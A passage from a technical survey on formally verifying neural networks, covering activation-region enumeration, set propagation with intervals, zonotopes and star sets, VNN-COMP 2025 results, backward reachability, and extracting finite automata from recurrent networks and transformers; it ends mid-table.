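Testing one complete pattern takes a single linear program. Deciding whether any allowed input leads to an output that meets a given condition is much harder. This problem is in NP, the class of problems for which a "yes" can be checked quickly, because the right pattern can be confirmed with one linear program. It is also NP-complete, meaning that every other problem in NP can be translated into it, and all known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Yarbrough and colleagues credit this result to Katz and colleagues (2017) and to Sälzer and Lange's *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2023).

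Stargalla and colleagues show where the difficulty comes from by encoding a SAT problem, in which every clause of a formula must hold, as a network. Each variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and each clause becomes a unit that outputs 0 if the clause holds. For example, "x₁ or not x₂" becomes ReLU(x₂ − x₁), which is 1 when x₁ is false and x₂ is true, the only case that violates the clause, and 0 otherwise.

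Inputs between 0 and 1 can make every clause unit output 0 even when the formula has no solution. For example, with two variables, no assignment satisfies all four clauses of the form "(not) x₁ or (not) x₂", but setting both inputs to 1/2 makes all four clause units output 0. Stargalla and colleagues therefore add first-layer units that measure how far each input is from the nearer of 0 and 1. A single unit in the second layer turns on only if these distances and the clause outputs add up to less than a small threshold, which is possible exactly when the formula has a solution. So it is NP-hard to decide even whether one unit in the second layer can ever be on.

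Stargalla and colleagues show that counting the activation patterns of a network with one hidden layer is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. This is consistent with the formula above, which assumes general position. Their proof uses boundaries that all pass through one point, and the number of inputs grows with the size of the problem. They also prove that deciding whether a network with two hidden layers computes a function with more than one affine piece is NP-complete. With three or more hidden layers, even a very rough estimate of the number of pieces is NP-hard to compute.

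Memory is less of an obstacle than time. Stargalla and colleagues show that, under some definitions of a region, regions can be counted using memory polynomial in the size of the network. A branching search can count patterns within this limit because it stores only the current branch and a running total, whereas Gaines and Bi's walk must store every region it has visited.

### The largest networks enumerated so far

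Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with RPM and with Relucent, the tool from Gaines and Bi's study. They used a 64-core processor and stopped each run after an hour. These are four of their eight networks:

| Network | Inputs | Units | Regions | Hyperlyve | RPM | Relucent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (landing a simulated spacecraft) | 8 | 128 | 734 | 4.6 s | 3.8 s | 36.5 s |
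| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 8.0 s | 350 s | 1,212 s |
| TaxiNet (steering an aircraft on a runway) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | 78 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |
| Rejoin (flying in formation) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | 940 s | over 1 h | over 1 h |

Yarbrough and colleagues describe Hyperlyve as over 150 times faster than competing tools. That figure matches the comparison with Relucent on ACAS Xu. Hyperlyve was about 44 times faster than RPM on the same network, but slightly slower than RPM on LunarLander.

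These counts cover only the regions inside a bounded set of inputs. Over the whole input space, the estimate nᵈ/d! is about 10¹⁷ regions for Rejoin. Gaines and Bi searched without such a limit and gave up after eight million regions on a network that predicts house prices in California. That network has eight inputs and 128 units, the same as LunarLander, which has 734 regions within its limits. The two networks were trained for different tasks, so the limits may not explain the whole difference. Restricting the inputs is reasonable for a controller whose sensors have known ranges, but the list then does not cover inputs outside those ranges.

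Another way to reduce the problem is to start partway through the network. For a classifier of handwritten digits, Gaines and Bi listed only the regions of the last three layers, which have eight units each, and took as input the five numbers that reach those layers. This treats every combination of the five numbers as possible, so the list is an over-approximation and may include patterns that no image can produce.

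None of these networks is close in size to a modern image classifier or language model. Hyperlyve processed almost 6,800 regions per second on Rejoin. At that rate, processing the 203 billion regions of a single layer with 100 units and eight inputs would take about 11 months. Language models also contain operations that are not piecewise linear, such as the softmax in their attention layers, so on/off patterns alone do not divide their inputs into linear regions.

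### What a full list is good for

Suppose the specification requires the output to stay below some limit. The output is an affine function on each region, so one linear program finds its maximum there. If the maximum is too high, the solver returns an input that causes the failure, and the tester can run the network on it. If no region fails, the property holds for every allowed input, apart from rounding errors and any regions missed because of a tolerance. The check produces no spurious counterexamples because it uses the network's exact function on each region.

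Yarbrough and colleagues use their lists to prove that a physical system settles at a resting point. They train a ReLU network to act as a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the resting point, positive elsewhere and always decreasing as the system moves, like the energy of a pendulum with friction. The function has a constant slope on each region, which makes it easier to check that it decreases. For a robot arm with two joints, Hyperlyve finished the check in 143 seconds, while two leading general-purpose verifiers timed out after an hour. One of those verifiers, Vibecheck, was about as fast or faster on some easier systems.

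The full list also shows where every failure is. For one faulty candidate function, all three tools found a first counterexample in about two seconds. Hyperlyve went on to find 221 counterexamples, one for each failing region, in about 12 seconds. However, these regions belong to the network that serves as the proof. The neural controllers in these experiments have no linear regions to list because they use tanh, a smooth activation function.

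Two inputs with the same activation pattern can produce very different outputs, so testing one input from each region is not enough. In the first region of Bollig's network, for example, the output can be any positive number, so a limit of 10 would hold in one part of the region and fail in another.

Different patterns can also give the same affine function. Bollig's network has four regions with area but computes only two affine functions, x₁ and x₂. Stargalla and colleagues give a six-unit example with seven patterns and three affine functions. They found six definitions of "linear region" in the literature that can give different counts for the same network, so a reported count means little without its definition. The number of patterns also depends on how the network is built, since adding a unit whose output is multiplied by zero can increase it without changing the network's output.

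An unfamiliar pattern is not a sign of failure either. Joyce and Verschelde trained small networks on images of handwritten digits and checked how many of the 10,000 test images had the same pattern as some training image. In networks with three layers of 32 units and no skip connections, only about 3,200 did. These networks still classified 93.9% of the test images correctly, so they must have correctly classified at least 6,000 images whose patterns had never occurred in training.

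## Following sets of states through layers and time steps

Many questions about a network can be answered without a full list of its activation patterns. To show that an output stays below a limit, it is enough to show that an over-approximation of the reachable set does too. Set propagation computes an over-approximation by passing a description of the whole input set through the network, one layer at a time.

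A small network shows what can go wrong. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, its two hidden units are ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and its output is their sum. One unit is always 0 and the other equals the absolute value of x, so the output lies between 0 and 1.

### Intervals, zonotopes and star sets

The simplest description is an interval for each unit, with a lower bound l and an upper bound u. For an affine layer Wx + b, let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The new bounds are

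lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

A ReLU applies max(0, z) to both bounds. In the example, each hidden unit ranges from 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic returns 0 to 2 for their sum. Each unit's range is correct, but the intervals don't record that both units depend on the same x and so can't both be 1.

A zonotope keeps track of such dependencies. It is the set of all points c + Gε, where c is a vector, G is a matrix and every entry of ε lies between −1 and 1. Two units that depend on the same entry of ε vary together. An affine layer turns c into Wc + b and G into WG, with no loss of precision. A ReLU is also exact if its input z has a known sign. If z can have either sign, the zonotope can't follow the bend in the function, so it uses a band between two parallel lines:

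λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz − λl, with λ = u/(u − l).

A new entry of ε records the position within the band. In the example, λ is 1/2, and the hidden units become x/2 + 1/4 + ε₁/4 and −x/2 + 1/4 + ε₂/4. When we add them, x cancels and leaves 1/2 + (ε₁ + ε₂)/4, which lies between 0 and 1, the exact range of the output. However, the first unit's range is now −1/2 to 1, which is wider than the interval from 0 to 1.

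A star set is the set of all points c + Vα for which α satisfies a list of linear inequalities. This is the form in which nnenum stores its sets. An affine layer changes c and V and leaves the inequalities alone. For a ReLU whose input can have either sign, there are two options. The exact one splits the star in two at z = 0, as in geometric path enumeration. The approximate one keeps a single star and adds a variable y for the unit's output, with three inequalities:

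y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ λ(z − l).

These describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU between l and u. In the example, the triangles give the correct range for each hidden unit and for the output. The star still contains the unreachable hidden state (1/2, 1/2), so a later layer that responded to both units being on could cause a false alarm.

| Description | Affine layer | ReLU whose input can have either sign | How to find a unit's range |
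|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Loses dependencies | Exact for each unit on its own | Read it off |
| Zonotope | Exact | A band, with one new column in G | Add up the absolute values in a row of G |
| Approximate star | Exact | A triangle, with one new variable | Solve two linear programs |
| Exact stars | Exact | Two stars in place of one | Solve linear programs for every star |

With m such units, the exact method can produce up to 2ᵐ stars.

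### Branch and bound

Interval arithmetic also gives the right answer if we split the input range at x = 0. When x is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is 0 and the sum is at most 1. The same holds for x between −1 and 0, with the units swapped. Branch and bound makes this into a general procedure:

1. Compute bounds on the output over the current set of inputs.
2. If the bounds satisfy the specification, the set is safe and needs no more work.
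3. Otherwise, run the network on some inputs from the set. If one of them fails, report it as a counterexample.
4. If none fails, split the set and repeat the procedure on each part.

The split point affects how many splits are needed. Suppose the specification requires the output to stay below 1.2. A split at x = 1/2 leaves the part from −1 to 1/2, where interval arithmetic returns 0 to 1.5, so that part needs another split.

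A verifier can also split on the sign of a unit instead of on an input. Once every unit in a part has a fixed sign, one linear program settles that part, so the procedure always ends. In the worst case it visits every activation pattern, but it saves work when the bounds settle a part while many signs are still undecided.

### What current verifiers can check

An annual competition compares these tools on the same networks and hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks and the extended track had nine. Each instance combines a network, a property and a time limit.

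The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with linear bound propagation. Linear bound propagation encloses each unit between two linear functions, then substitutes these backwards from the output until the bounds depend only on the input. In the example above, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2, so the sum is at most 1. The computation is mostly matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly. Kaulen and colleagues observe that the best tools are converging on this approach.

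α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances (95%) and 606 of the 749 extended ones (81%). An instance counts as solved if the tool either proves the property or finds a valid counterexample. Five of the benchmarks show the range:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence vectors gets the same label | 1,080 of 1,080 |
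| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about turn advisories | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if each pixel changes by at most 1/255 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small changes to the image | 129 of 200 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly | 18 of 18 |

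The sentence classifier accounts for 40% of the regular instances, and without it the share solved falls to 92%. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks excluded instances that a simpler method could already prove, so their scores understate how often verification succeeds on such networks. Even so, parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but some of its properties involved changes to only a single pixel, which leave most of the network's behaviour fixed.

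None of these results covers a full language model. In the sentence benchmark, a language model first turns each sentence into a vector, and the proofs apply only to the small classifier that takes the vector as input.

Progress is easiest to see on ACAS Xu, because researchers have used the same properties since 2017. The system advises an aircraft on how to turn to avoid another, and consists of 45 networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units each. Four properties apply to every network and six more to one network each, which makes 186 instances. When the benchmark was new, some took days and others never finished. In 2025, with a limit of 116 seconds, three tools solved all 186 with matching results, 139 holding and 47 failing. One was nnenum, which uses star sets, ran without a graphics processor, and needed less than two seconds for several of the easier instances. NNV also uses star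 sets but solved only 110, so performance does not depend on the representation alone.

A verifier can also be wrong. One benchmark consists of 50 instances, each with a counterexample hidden by the designers. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools wrongly reported 12 and 18 of the instances as safe. Programming errors and rounding can both cause such mistakes.

### Errors that grow over time

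For a recurrent network, or a controller in a loop with a physical system, the output set of one step becomes the input set of the next. If that set includes unreachable states, they produce more unreachable states in the next step.

For example, let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, starting between −1 and 1. A network computes the steering command u = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, and the vehicle moves to

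x' = x − u/2.

The distance therefore halves at every step. Interval arithmetic finds that u lies between −1 and 1, like x, and then treats the two as independent. It allows for a vehicle at 1 that receives the command meant for a vehicle at −1, which would move it to 1.5. The bound grows by half at every step, even though the real vehicle approaches the centre. A zonotope keeps most of the link between x and u, and its bound shrinks by a quarter at every step:

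| Steps | Largest real distance | Zonotope bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.24 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 57.7 |

An approximate star set gives the exact range here, but in general its errors also accumulate, because the triangles contain points that are not on the graph of the ReLU.

One way to avoid this build-up is to unroll the system by connecting k copies of the network in a row and analysing them as one feed-forward network. This keeps every dependency between steps, but n units become nk units, each of which may need a split. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) instead represents the sets as hybrid zonotopes. A hybrid zonotope is a zonotope with added linear equations and binary variables, each of which is either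 −1 or 1. Each binary variable can record whether a unit is on or off, so a hybrid zonotope with m binary variables can represent up to 2ᵐ pieces.

At each step, the method joins the hidden state from the previous step with the new input, ensuring that both come from the same starting state. This gives the exact reachable set without building an unrolled network. But the description still grows by one binary variable, four continuous variables and three equations for every unit whose sign is uncertain. To limit this growth, a user can cap the number of binary variables. The method then keeps the uncertain units with the largest triangle areas, −lu/2, exact and uses the triangle for the rest.

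Zhang and Xu tested this on two carts connected by springs. One recurrent network with four hidden units models the carts, and another with eight hidden units controls them. The four state variables are the carts' positions and velocities, and the analysis runs from step 1 to step 5, with steps a tenth of a second apart. The number of uncertain units rose from three at step 2 to nine at step 5, so nine binary variables were enough for an exact answer. With only two, the sets were larger but still contained every reachable state. Zhang and Xu report no running times, and an example with 12 hidden units is little evidence of how the method would perform on a large recurrent network.

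### Replacing the steps with an invariant

In the vehicle example, the zonotope calculation shows that any x between −1 and 1 leads to an x' between −3/4 and 3/4. The range from −1 to 1 is therefore an invariant. A vehicle that starts in this range never leaves it, so there is no need to follow the individual steps.

Intervals can also prove this if the range is split at zero. If x is between 0 and 1, then u is also between 0 and 1, so x − u/2 lies between −1/2 and 1. By symmetry, the negative half leads to values between −1 and 1/2. Both results lie inside the original range. Without the split, the interval bound of 1.5 would be too loose to prove it. The errors don't accumulate because the proof covers only one step, starting from the whole candidate set.

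VNN-COMP 2025 included a benchmark of this kind, cersyve. A neural network defines a set of states that is meant to be safe, and the verifier checks that the set satisfies the safety constraints and that no step leads out of it. To make this an ordinary verification problem, the benchmark combines the controller, the physical system and the network that defines the set into a single network. α,β-CROWN solved all 12 instances, proving six and refuting six. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six state variables, but the check covers the entire bounded state space. Most benchmarks check only small regions around a few examples.

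Finding a suitable invariant is the hard part, as it was for Intel's engineers. Zhang and Xu describe earlier work that infers invariants automatically and replaces a recurrent network with a smaller feed-forward one that over-approximates it. This scales better than unrolling, but it may be inconclusive.

### Searching backwards from the bad states

Set propagation can also run backward from the failure states. If an over-approximation of the states that lead to failure contains no starting state, the system is safe for the number of steps covered. If it does contain one, running the system from that state shows whether the failure is real.

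In the vehicle example, the state after two steps is x/4. If being more than 0.2 from the centre at that point counts as a failure, the backward search returns every start more than 0.8 from the centre. A forward search would only show that some start fails.

Zhang and Xu's method can work in both directions because it stores pairs of a first state and the state it leads to at step t. Restricting the first state to the starting states gives the forward set, and restricting the second to the failure states gives the backward set. For the carts, they used this to find every starting state in a given box that leads to an unsafe region at step 5. They still prefer forward search for proving safety because there are usually far fewer starting states than possible states, and a smaller set leaves fewer units uncertain.

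Bak and Tran applied backward search to ACAS Xu in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). The properties in the competition concern single advisories, but the system is meant to prevent collisions over a whole encounter. Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to points on a grid. All states in a cell round to the same point and get the same advisory, so running a network once gives the advisory for the whole cell. They then searched backwards from collisions. Whenever this failed to prove safety, they made the grid finer, until they found collisions that also occur without rounding. They found these collisions even though they assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate obedience to each advisory and an intruder that flies straight.

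*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes two backward sets at once. Every input in the inner set leads to the target, and no input outside the outer set does. The method applies to networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials instead of ReLUs. The coefficients of such a polynomial bound its values, so finding ranges takes little computation.

BernBRS alternates between bounding the output from the inputs and using the target to narrow the ranges of earlier layers. When this leaves a region undecided, it splits the input or hidden unit with the largest estimated reduction in the gap between the bounds. This tends to be an input when there are few inputs and a hidden unit when there are many inputs. It can also restrict several units at once, since most inputs give each unit a value in a narrow central range. It splits off the low and high values of the first unit, then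 those of the second within what remains, and so on. This gives at most 2p + 1 parts for p units, compared with 3ᵖ if every unit were split into three ranges.

Albool and Shoukry tested image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters, and no run took more than 176 seconds. The inputs were all the images in a small box around a test image, and they chose the target so that about half of the box met it. For a small digit classifier with two layers of 100 units, the inner set covered 85% of the true set on average. For two versions of the largest traffic-sign classifier, it covered 37% and 6%. An older method that they adapted for comparison returned an empty inner set in all 108 runs. They did not compare BernBRS with the strongest backward methods for ReLU networks, because those methods don't support Bernstein activations.

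They also analysed falls of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables and a controller with 128 hidden units. Merging the controller with a linear model of the robot gave a network with two layers per time step. They searched backwards from five recorded falls for up to 20 steps, or one second. The certificates apply to the linear model, not to the simulator, whose behaviour can differ when a foot hits the ground.

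In another test, they trained a Bernstein network to imitate the last block of TinyBERT, a small language model used here to classify sentences as positive or negative. They let one word of each sentence vary within a box around its vector. BernBRS proved that 6,320 of the 6,321 candidate words inside the boxes left the imitation's label unchanged. All 6,321 also left TinyBERT's label unchanged when tested, but this was not proved. The words included "ruthless" in a sentence labeled positive, so proving that a label is stable does not show that it is correct.

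### Listing the safe inputs

An engineer may want to know where a network is safe, not only whether it ever fails. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024) call this the AllDNN-Verification problem, which is to list all the regions of the input space where a given property holds for a given network. The problem is #P-hard, but for a small ReLU network, one could solve it by listing the linear regions and removing the failing part of each. The inner set of BernBRS gives a partial list of regions that are proven safe. Such a list can leave out some safe inputs as long as it includes no failing ones.

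Marzari and colleagues propose a faster method, ε-ProVe. It runs the network on n random points in a box of inputs and uses the range of the outputs to estimate the true range. If the whole estimated range is safe, it adds the box to the list. If the whole range is unsafe, it discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats, down to a minimum size set by ε.

The true range may be wider than the estimate, so a listed box may contain failures, and the method gives only a statistical guarantee. If less than a fraction R of a box is safe, the probability that n independent random points in it are all safe is less than Rⁿ. So if all n points are safe, we can say with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of the box is safe. For R = 99.5%, 1,379 points are enough for 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the network. For the same confidence in 1,000 boxes together, each box needs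 2,757 points.

The remaining 0.5% may matter. If failures fill 0.1% of a box, 1,379 random points miss them all about a quarter of the time. The box then goes on the list, and it is true that at least 99.5% of it is safe. These failures may be acceptable if the inputs in use are spread evenly over the box, but not if an attacker can choose the inputs.

In an extreme case, the networks in one VNN-COMP benchmark encode logical formulas, much as in the proof by Stargalla and colleagues, and only inputs whose values are all exactly 0 or 1 can violate the property. These failures are isolated points with no volume, so random sampling has no chance of finding them. Kaulen and colleagues report that three verifiers solved all 100 instances. SobolBox, which samples inputs and then searches nearby for extreme outputs, solved 10 and was penalized for incorrect or unsupported answers on 33.

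## Turning a recurrent network's hidden states into a finite automaton

A search through a recurrent network's hidden states may never run out of new ones, but many of the states it finds may lead to the same behaviour. If an engineer can sort the states into a few groups by behaviour, a small finite automaton can stand in for the network, and a search can explore that automaton completely.

The machine is usually a deterministic finite automaton. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite alphabet of input symbols, and a rule that gives the next state for every state and symbol. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a sequence if it is in one of them after reading the last symbol. The accepted sequences form its language. For example, an automaton that accepts sequences with an odd number of 1s needs two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 1 switches between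 them and a 0 changes nothing. A language is regular if it is the language of some finite automaton. A Moore machine works the same way but gives each state an output label, which isn't limited to accept or reject.

### One sample per cell

In 1996, Omlin and Giles proposed a way to extract an automaton by cutting the hidden space into cells. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, describe it as a breadth-first search over the cells:

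1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals, which cuts the space into boxes.
2. Start with the box that contains the network's starting state, and keep that state as the box's sample.
3. Run the network from the sample on each input symbol. The boxes where it lands are the successors.
4. If a successor is new, keep the state that landed there as its sample and explore it later.
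5. Stop when no unexplored boxes remain.

The one-neuron network, with h' = h/2 + x/2, shows how this can succeed or fail. Suppose we make a single cut at 0.5. The lower cell's sample is 0, which leads to 0 on input 0 and to 0.5 on input 1. The state 0.5 lies in the upper cell and leads to 0.25 and 0.75. No new cells appear, so the search stops with two states. This automaton is exact because, for any h between 0 and 1, input 0 gives h/2, which is below 0.5, and input 1 gives (h + 1)/2, which is at least 0.5. The cell therefore always matches the latest input.

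With the cut at 0.6 instead, the sample 0 again leads to 0 and 0.5, but both now lie in the lower cell, so the search stops with one state. Yet the inputs 1, 1 take the network to 0.75, which is in the upper cell.

The search fails because 0 and 0.5 share a cell but respond differently to a 1. Every cell the search lists is reachable, since each sample is a real state of the network, but the search can miss other reachable cells. Counterexample-guided refinement avoids this but requires following the whole cell instead of one sample.

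### When a partition is exact

One sample is enough if, for each input symbol, all the reachable states in a cell lead to the same next cell. If the states in each cell also share an output, the automaton agrees with the network on sequences of every length.

We can repair the cut at 0.6 by adding more cuts. On input 1, the network enters the upper cell exactly when h is at least 0.2, so we need a cut there. That cut requires one at 0.4, which requires one at 0.8. The cut at 0.8 requires one at 0.6, which we already have. The result is an exact automaton with five states:

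| Cell | After input 0 | After input 1 | h at least 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 to 0.2 | A | C | no |
| B: 0.2 to 0.4 | A | D | no |
| C: 0.4 to 0.6 | B | D | no |
| D: 0.6 to 0.8 | B | E | yes |
| E: 0.8 to 1 | C | E | yes |

Each new cut lies at twice the previous one, minus 1 if the doubled value exceeds 1. For the earlier failure condition, h above 0.999, this rule gives 103 cuts and 104 cells before the cuts repeat. The resulting automaton covers runs of every length, unlike the fixed-depth search.

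If the first cut is at an irrational number, such as 1/√2, the cuts never repeat, so no finite automaton can give the right answer for every sequence. This follows from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which Marzouk (2020) explains in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*. Two sequences are equivalent if, for every continuation, both are accepted or both are rejected. A language is regular exactly when it has finitely many classes of equivalent sequences, and each class corresponds to one state of the smallest automaton.

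Even when a small automaton exists, a regular grid may be a poor way to find it. Omlin and Giles demonstrated their grid method on networks with eight hidden values. Weiss and colleagues tried it on much larger networks, dividing each unit's range into only two intervals, but 50 units still give 2⁵⁰ cells, or about 10¹⁵. The search did not finish within 1,000 seconds, and the partial automata it produced often had more than 60,000 states and covered almost no sequences of length 1,000. They were often over 99% accurate on the sequences they covered, but perhaps only because nearly every hidden state fell in a separate cell.

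### Learning the automaton from queries

Weiss and colleagues start with no partition and add distinctions as needed. They use L*, an algorithm Dana Angluin published in 1987 that learns an automaton from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a given sequence belongs to the language, and they answer it by running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton is correct and, if not, returns a sequence on which it is wrong.

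L* keeps a table with a row for each sequence and a column for each continuation. Each entry records whether the network accepts the sequence followed by the continuation. Sequences with identical rows count as one state, and a counterexample adds a column that separates some of them.

Suppose the one-neuron network accepts when h is at least 0.6. It rejects the empty sequence, 0 and 1, so L* first proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. The counterexample 1, 1 adds a column for the continuation 1, which separates the empty sequence from 1, and L* next proposes an automaton with three states. This automaton wrongly accepts 1, 0, 0, 1, which brings h only to 0.5625. That counterexample leads to a four-state automaton, and the counterexample 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 then leads to the exact five-state automaton above.

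Finding counterexamples is the hard part, because there are infinitely many sequences to check. Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed automaton with a partition of the hidden space by exploring both breadth-first at the same time. If the network and the automaton classify a sequence differently during this search, that sequence is a counterexample. If one cell of the partition corresponds to two states of the automaton, the algorithm finds a continuation that separates those states and runs the network on it. The result shows whether the automaton is wrong or the cell is too coarse. The algorithm splits a coarse cell in two with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two sets of points.

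This search can also stop too early. If the whole space were one cell, it would check only 0 and 0.5 in the example and accept the one-state proposal, the same mistake as with the cut at 0.6. To prevent this, Weiss and colleagues supply one accepted and one rejected sequence at the start and split the space finely the first time, usually along ten dimensions at once. Every counterexample they report is real because they check it against the network. But agreement between the proposal and the partition does not prove that either matches the network.

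The method was tested on LSTMs and GRUs, two widely used kinds of recurrent network. The Tomita languages are seven small regular languages used as a standard benchmark.

| Language | Result |
|---|---|
| Seven Tomita languages, automata of up to 5 states | The correct automaton each time, in under 2 seconds |
| Nine random languages, automata of 10 states | 10 or 11 states in eight runs and 155 in one; at least 99.8% average agreement with the networks |
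| Balanced parentheses among letters | Correct up to nesting depth 8; 99.98% agreement on the training sequences |
| Simple email addresses | 134 states before time ran out; agreement near chance |

Balanced parentheses can nest to any depth, so they do not form a regular language, and a finite automaton can match them only up to a fixed depth. When Weiss and colleagues looked for counterexamples by random sampling instead, they reached a depth of only two or three.

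The email network, the most relevant case for pre-deployment testing, had classified all 40,000 training and 2,000 test sequences correctly. Within seconds, extraction found that the network also accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem", which are not email addresses. Random sampling found no errors in 400 seconds. So extraction can be a good way to find bugs even when it fails to produce a usable automaton.

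### Merging states that lie close together

*Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022) describes a way to extract an automaton without equivalence queries. The method runs the network on a sample of sequences and builds a tree with one node for every prefix (initial part of a sequence). Each node stores the network's hidden vector and its accept-or-reject output for that prefix. Two nodes are then merged if their outputs match and their vectors point in nearly the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.99). Merging creates loops, which let the automaton handle sequences longer than those in the sample. A standard algorithm then reduces the result to the smallest equivalent automaton.

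With 300 sequences of length 10, this method recovered the correct automaton for the first six Tomita languages in all five runs. For the seventh, it succeeded in three of the five runs, with an average accuracy of 99.6%. An older method that groups hidden vectors into a preset number of clusters scored 57% on that language. When Merrill and Tsilivis lowered the similarity threshold to 0.5 for one language, so many states merged that the automaton accepted only the empty sequence.

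The merging rule compares two states' positions and outputs, but not the states that follow them, so it does not guarantee an exact partition. It works best when the units are saturated, meaning that large weights push their tanh outputs close to −1 or 1. In the extreme case, every state is a vector of 1s and −1s. With 100 units, two such vectors that differ in one place have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so the 0.99 threshold merges only identical states.

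This may explain why longer training makes extraction easier. Merrill and Tsilivis compared a network after 2 and after 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Both versions had perfect accuracy on held-out sequences, but extracting the correct automaton from the later one took far fewer sequences. For the first six languages, the number of states after merging also tended to fall as training continued, with some sharp temporary rises. Training seems to compress the network's state space after its accuracy stops improving. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest growing saturation as one possible cause but call their explanations speculative.

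Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, followed this process in a network with 100 ReLU units. They trained it on every sequence of up to ten symbols to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd. At each epoch they extracted an automaton, treating sequences with coinciding hidden vectors as one state. The automaton first grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training sequence. As the training error reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until every transition led to an existing state. At that point the network also became accurate on much longer sequences, in tests up to length 10,000.

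Their explanation is that gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, can reduce the error fastest by moving two nearby hidden vectors together. Their model predicts that two vectors merge only if the input sequences that produced them require the same output after every continuation in the training data. All 103,460 pairs that merged met this condition. The model also predicts that merging requires enough data, small initial weights and sufficiently long sequences. States for short sequences may therefore stay separate, so the automaton can be larger than the task requires.

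A network may also make fewer distinctions than the task requires. In *Representing Formal Languages*, Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained networks on about 500 regular languages with automata of up to 14 states, then tried to decode the automaton's state from the hidden vector. Decoding accuracy fell as the automata grew, and more complex decoders did not help. The hidden vectors corresponded better to groups of automaton states than to individual states. In one case, a network did not distinguish between two of the automaton's six states. Extraction recovers the automaton the network implements, which may not be the intended one.

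A finite automaton may only approximate some networks. Merrill and Tsilivis note that LSTMs, for example, can count, which requires memory that grows with the length of the sequence.

### Giving the network a finite memory

Another option is to change the network so that its memory takes only finitely many values. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, do this for networks that choose actions in games. They first run the trained network and record its hidden vectors and its internal descriptions of the screen. They then train quantized bottleneck networks, each of which compresses a vector into a few units with values −1, 0 or 1 and reconstructs the original from them. They insert one bottleneck into the path that carries memory from step to step and another into the path that carries observations. If performance drops, they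 train the modified network further to imitate the original.

Koul and colleagues tested this on three artificial tasks that use memory in different ways, with four combinations of bottleneck sizes for each. The modified network performed perfectly in 11 of the 12 cases and reached 98% in the remaining case. They also extracted machines for six Atari games. The smallest machine for a perfect Pong player had three memory states and ten kinds of observation. The machines showed that the network made no meaningful use of its memory in some games and no meaningful use of its observations in others. The researchers could not train good Atari players with quantized memory from scratch, so they needed the original network as a guide.

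The machine contains only states and transitions that occurred in recorded runs, so it can miss reachable ones. An exhaustive search is sometimes possible. If the memory and observation bottlenecks have eight units each, each bottleneck has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible values. Together they have about 43 million combinations, and a computer can check them all. The result would be an over-approximation, because some observation codes may not correspond to any real screen. It would also apply only to the modified network, so the developer would have to deploy that version.

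### Extracting machines from transformers

Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, apply the method of Weiss and colleagues to transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Transformers have no hidden vector that passes from one step to the next, so Adriaensen and Maene treat the activations just before the output layer as the state, once the transformer has read the whole sequence so far. To follow a transition, they add a symbol and run the transformer again.

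However, a transformer's full internal state is the whole context, not just these activations, so two sequences with the same final activations may diverge later.

Adriaensen and Maene trained small one-layer transformers on sequences of 32 symbols and tested them on sequences of 100. These are five of their seven languages, with accuracy measured on the last ten symbols and averaged over three runs:

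| Language | Transformer's accuracy | Extracted machine's agreement with it | Correct machine extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 1s | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Balanced nesting up to depth 2 | 100% | 100% | 3 of 3 |
| Position on a line of three squares | 95% | 95% | 3 of 3 |
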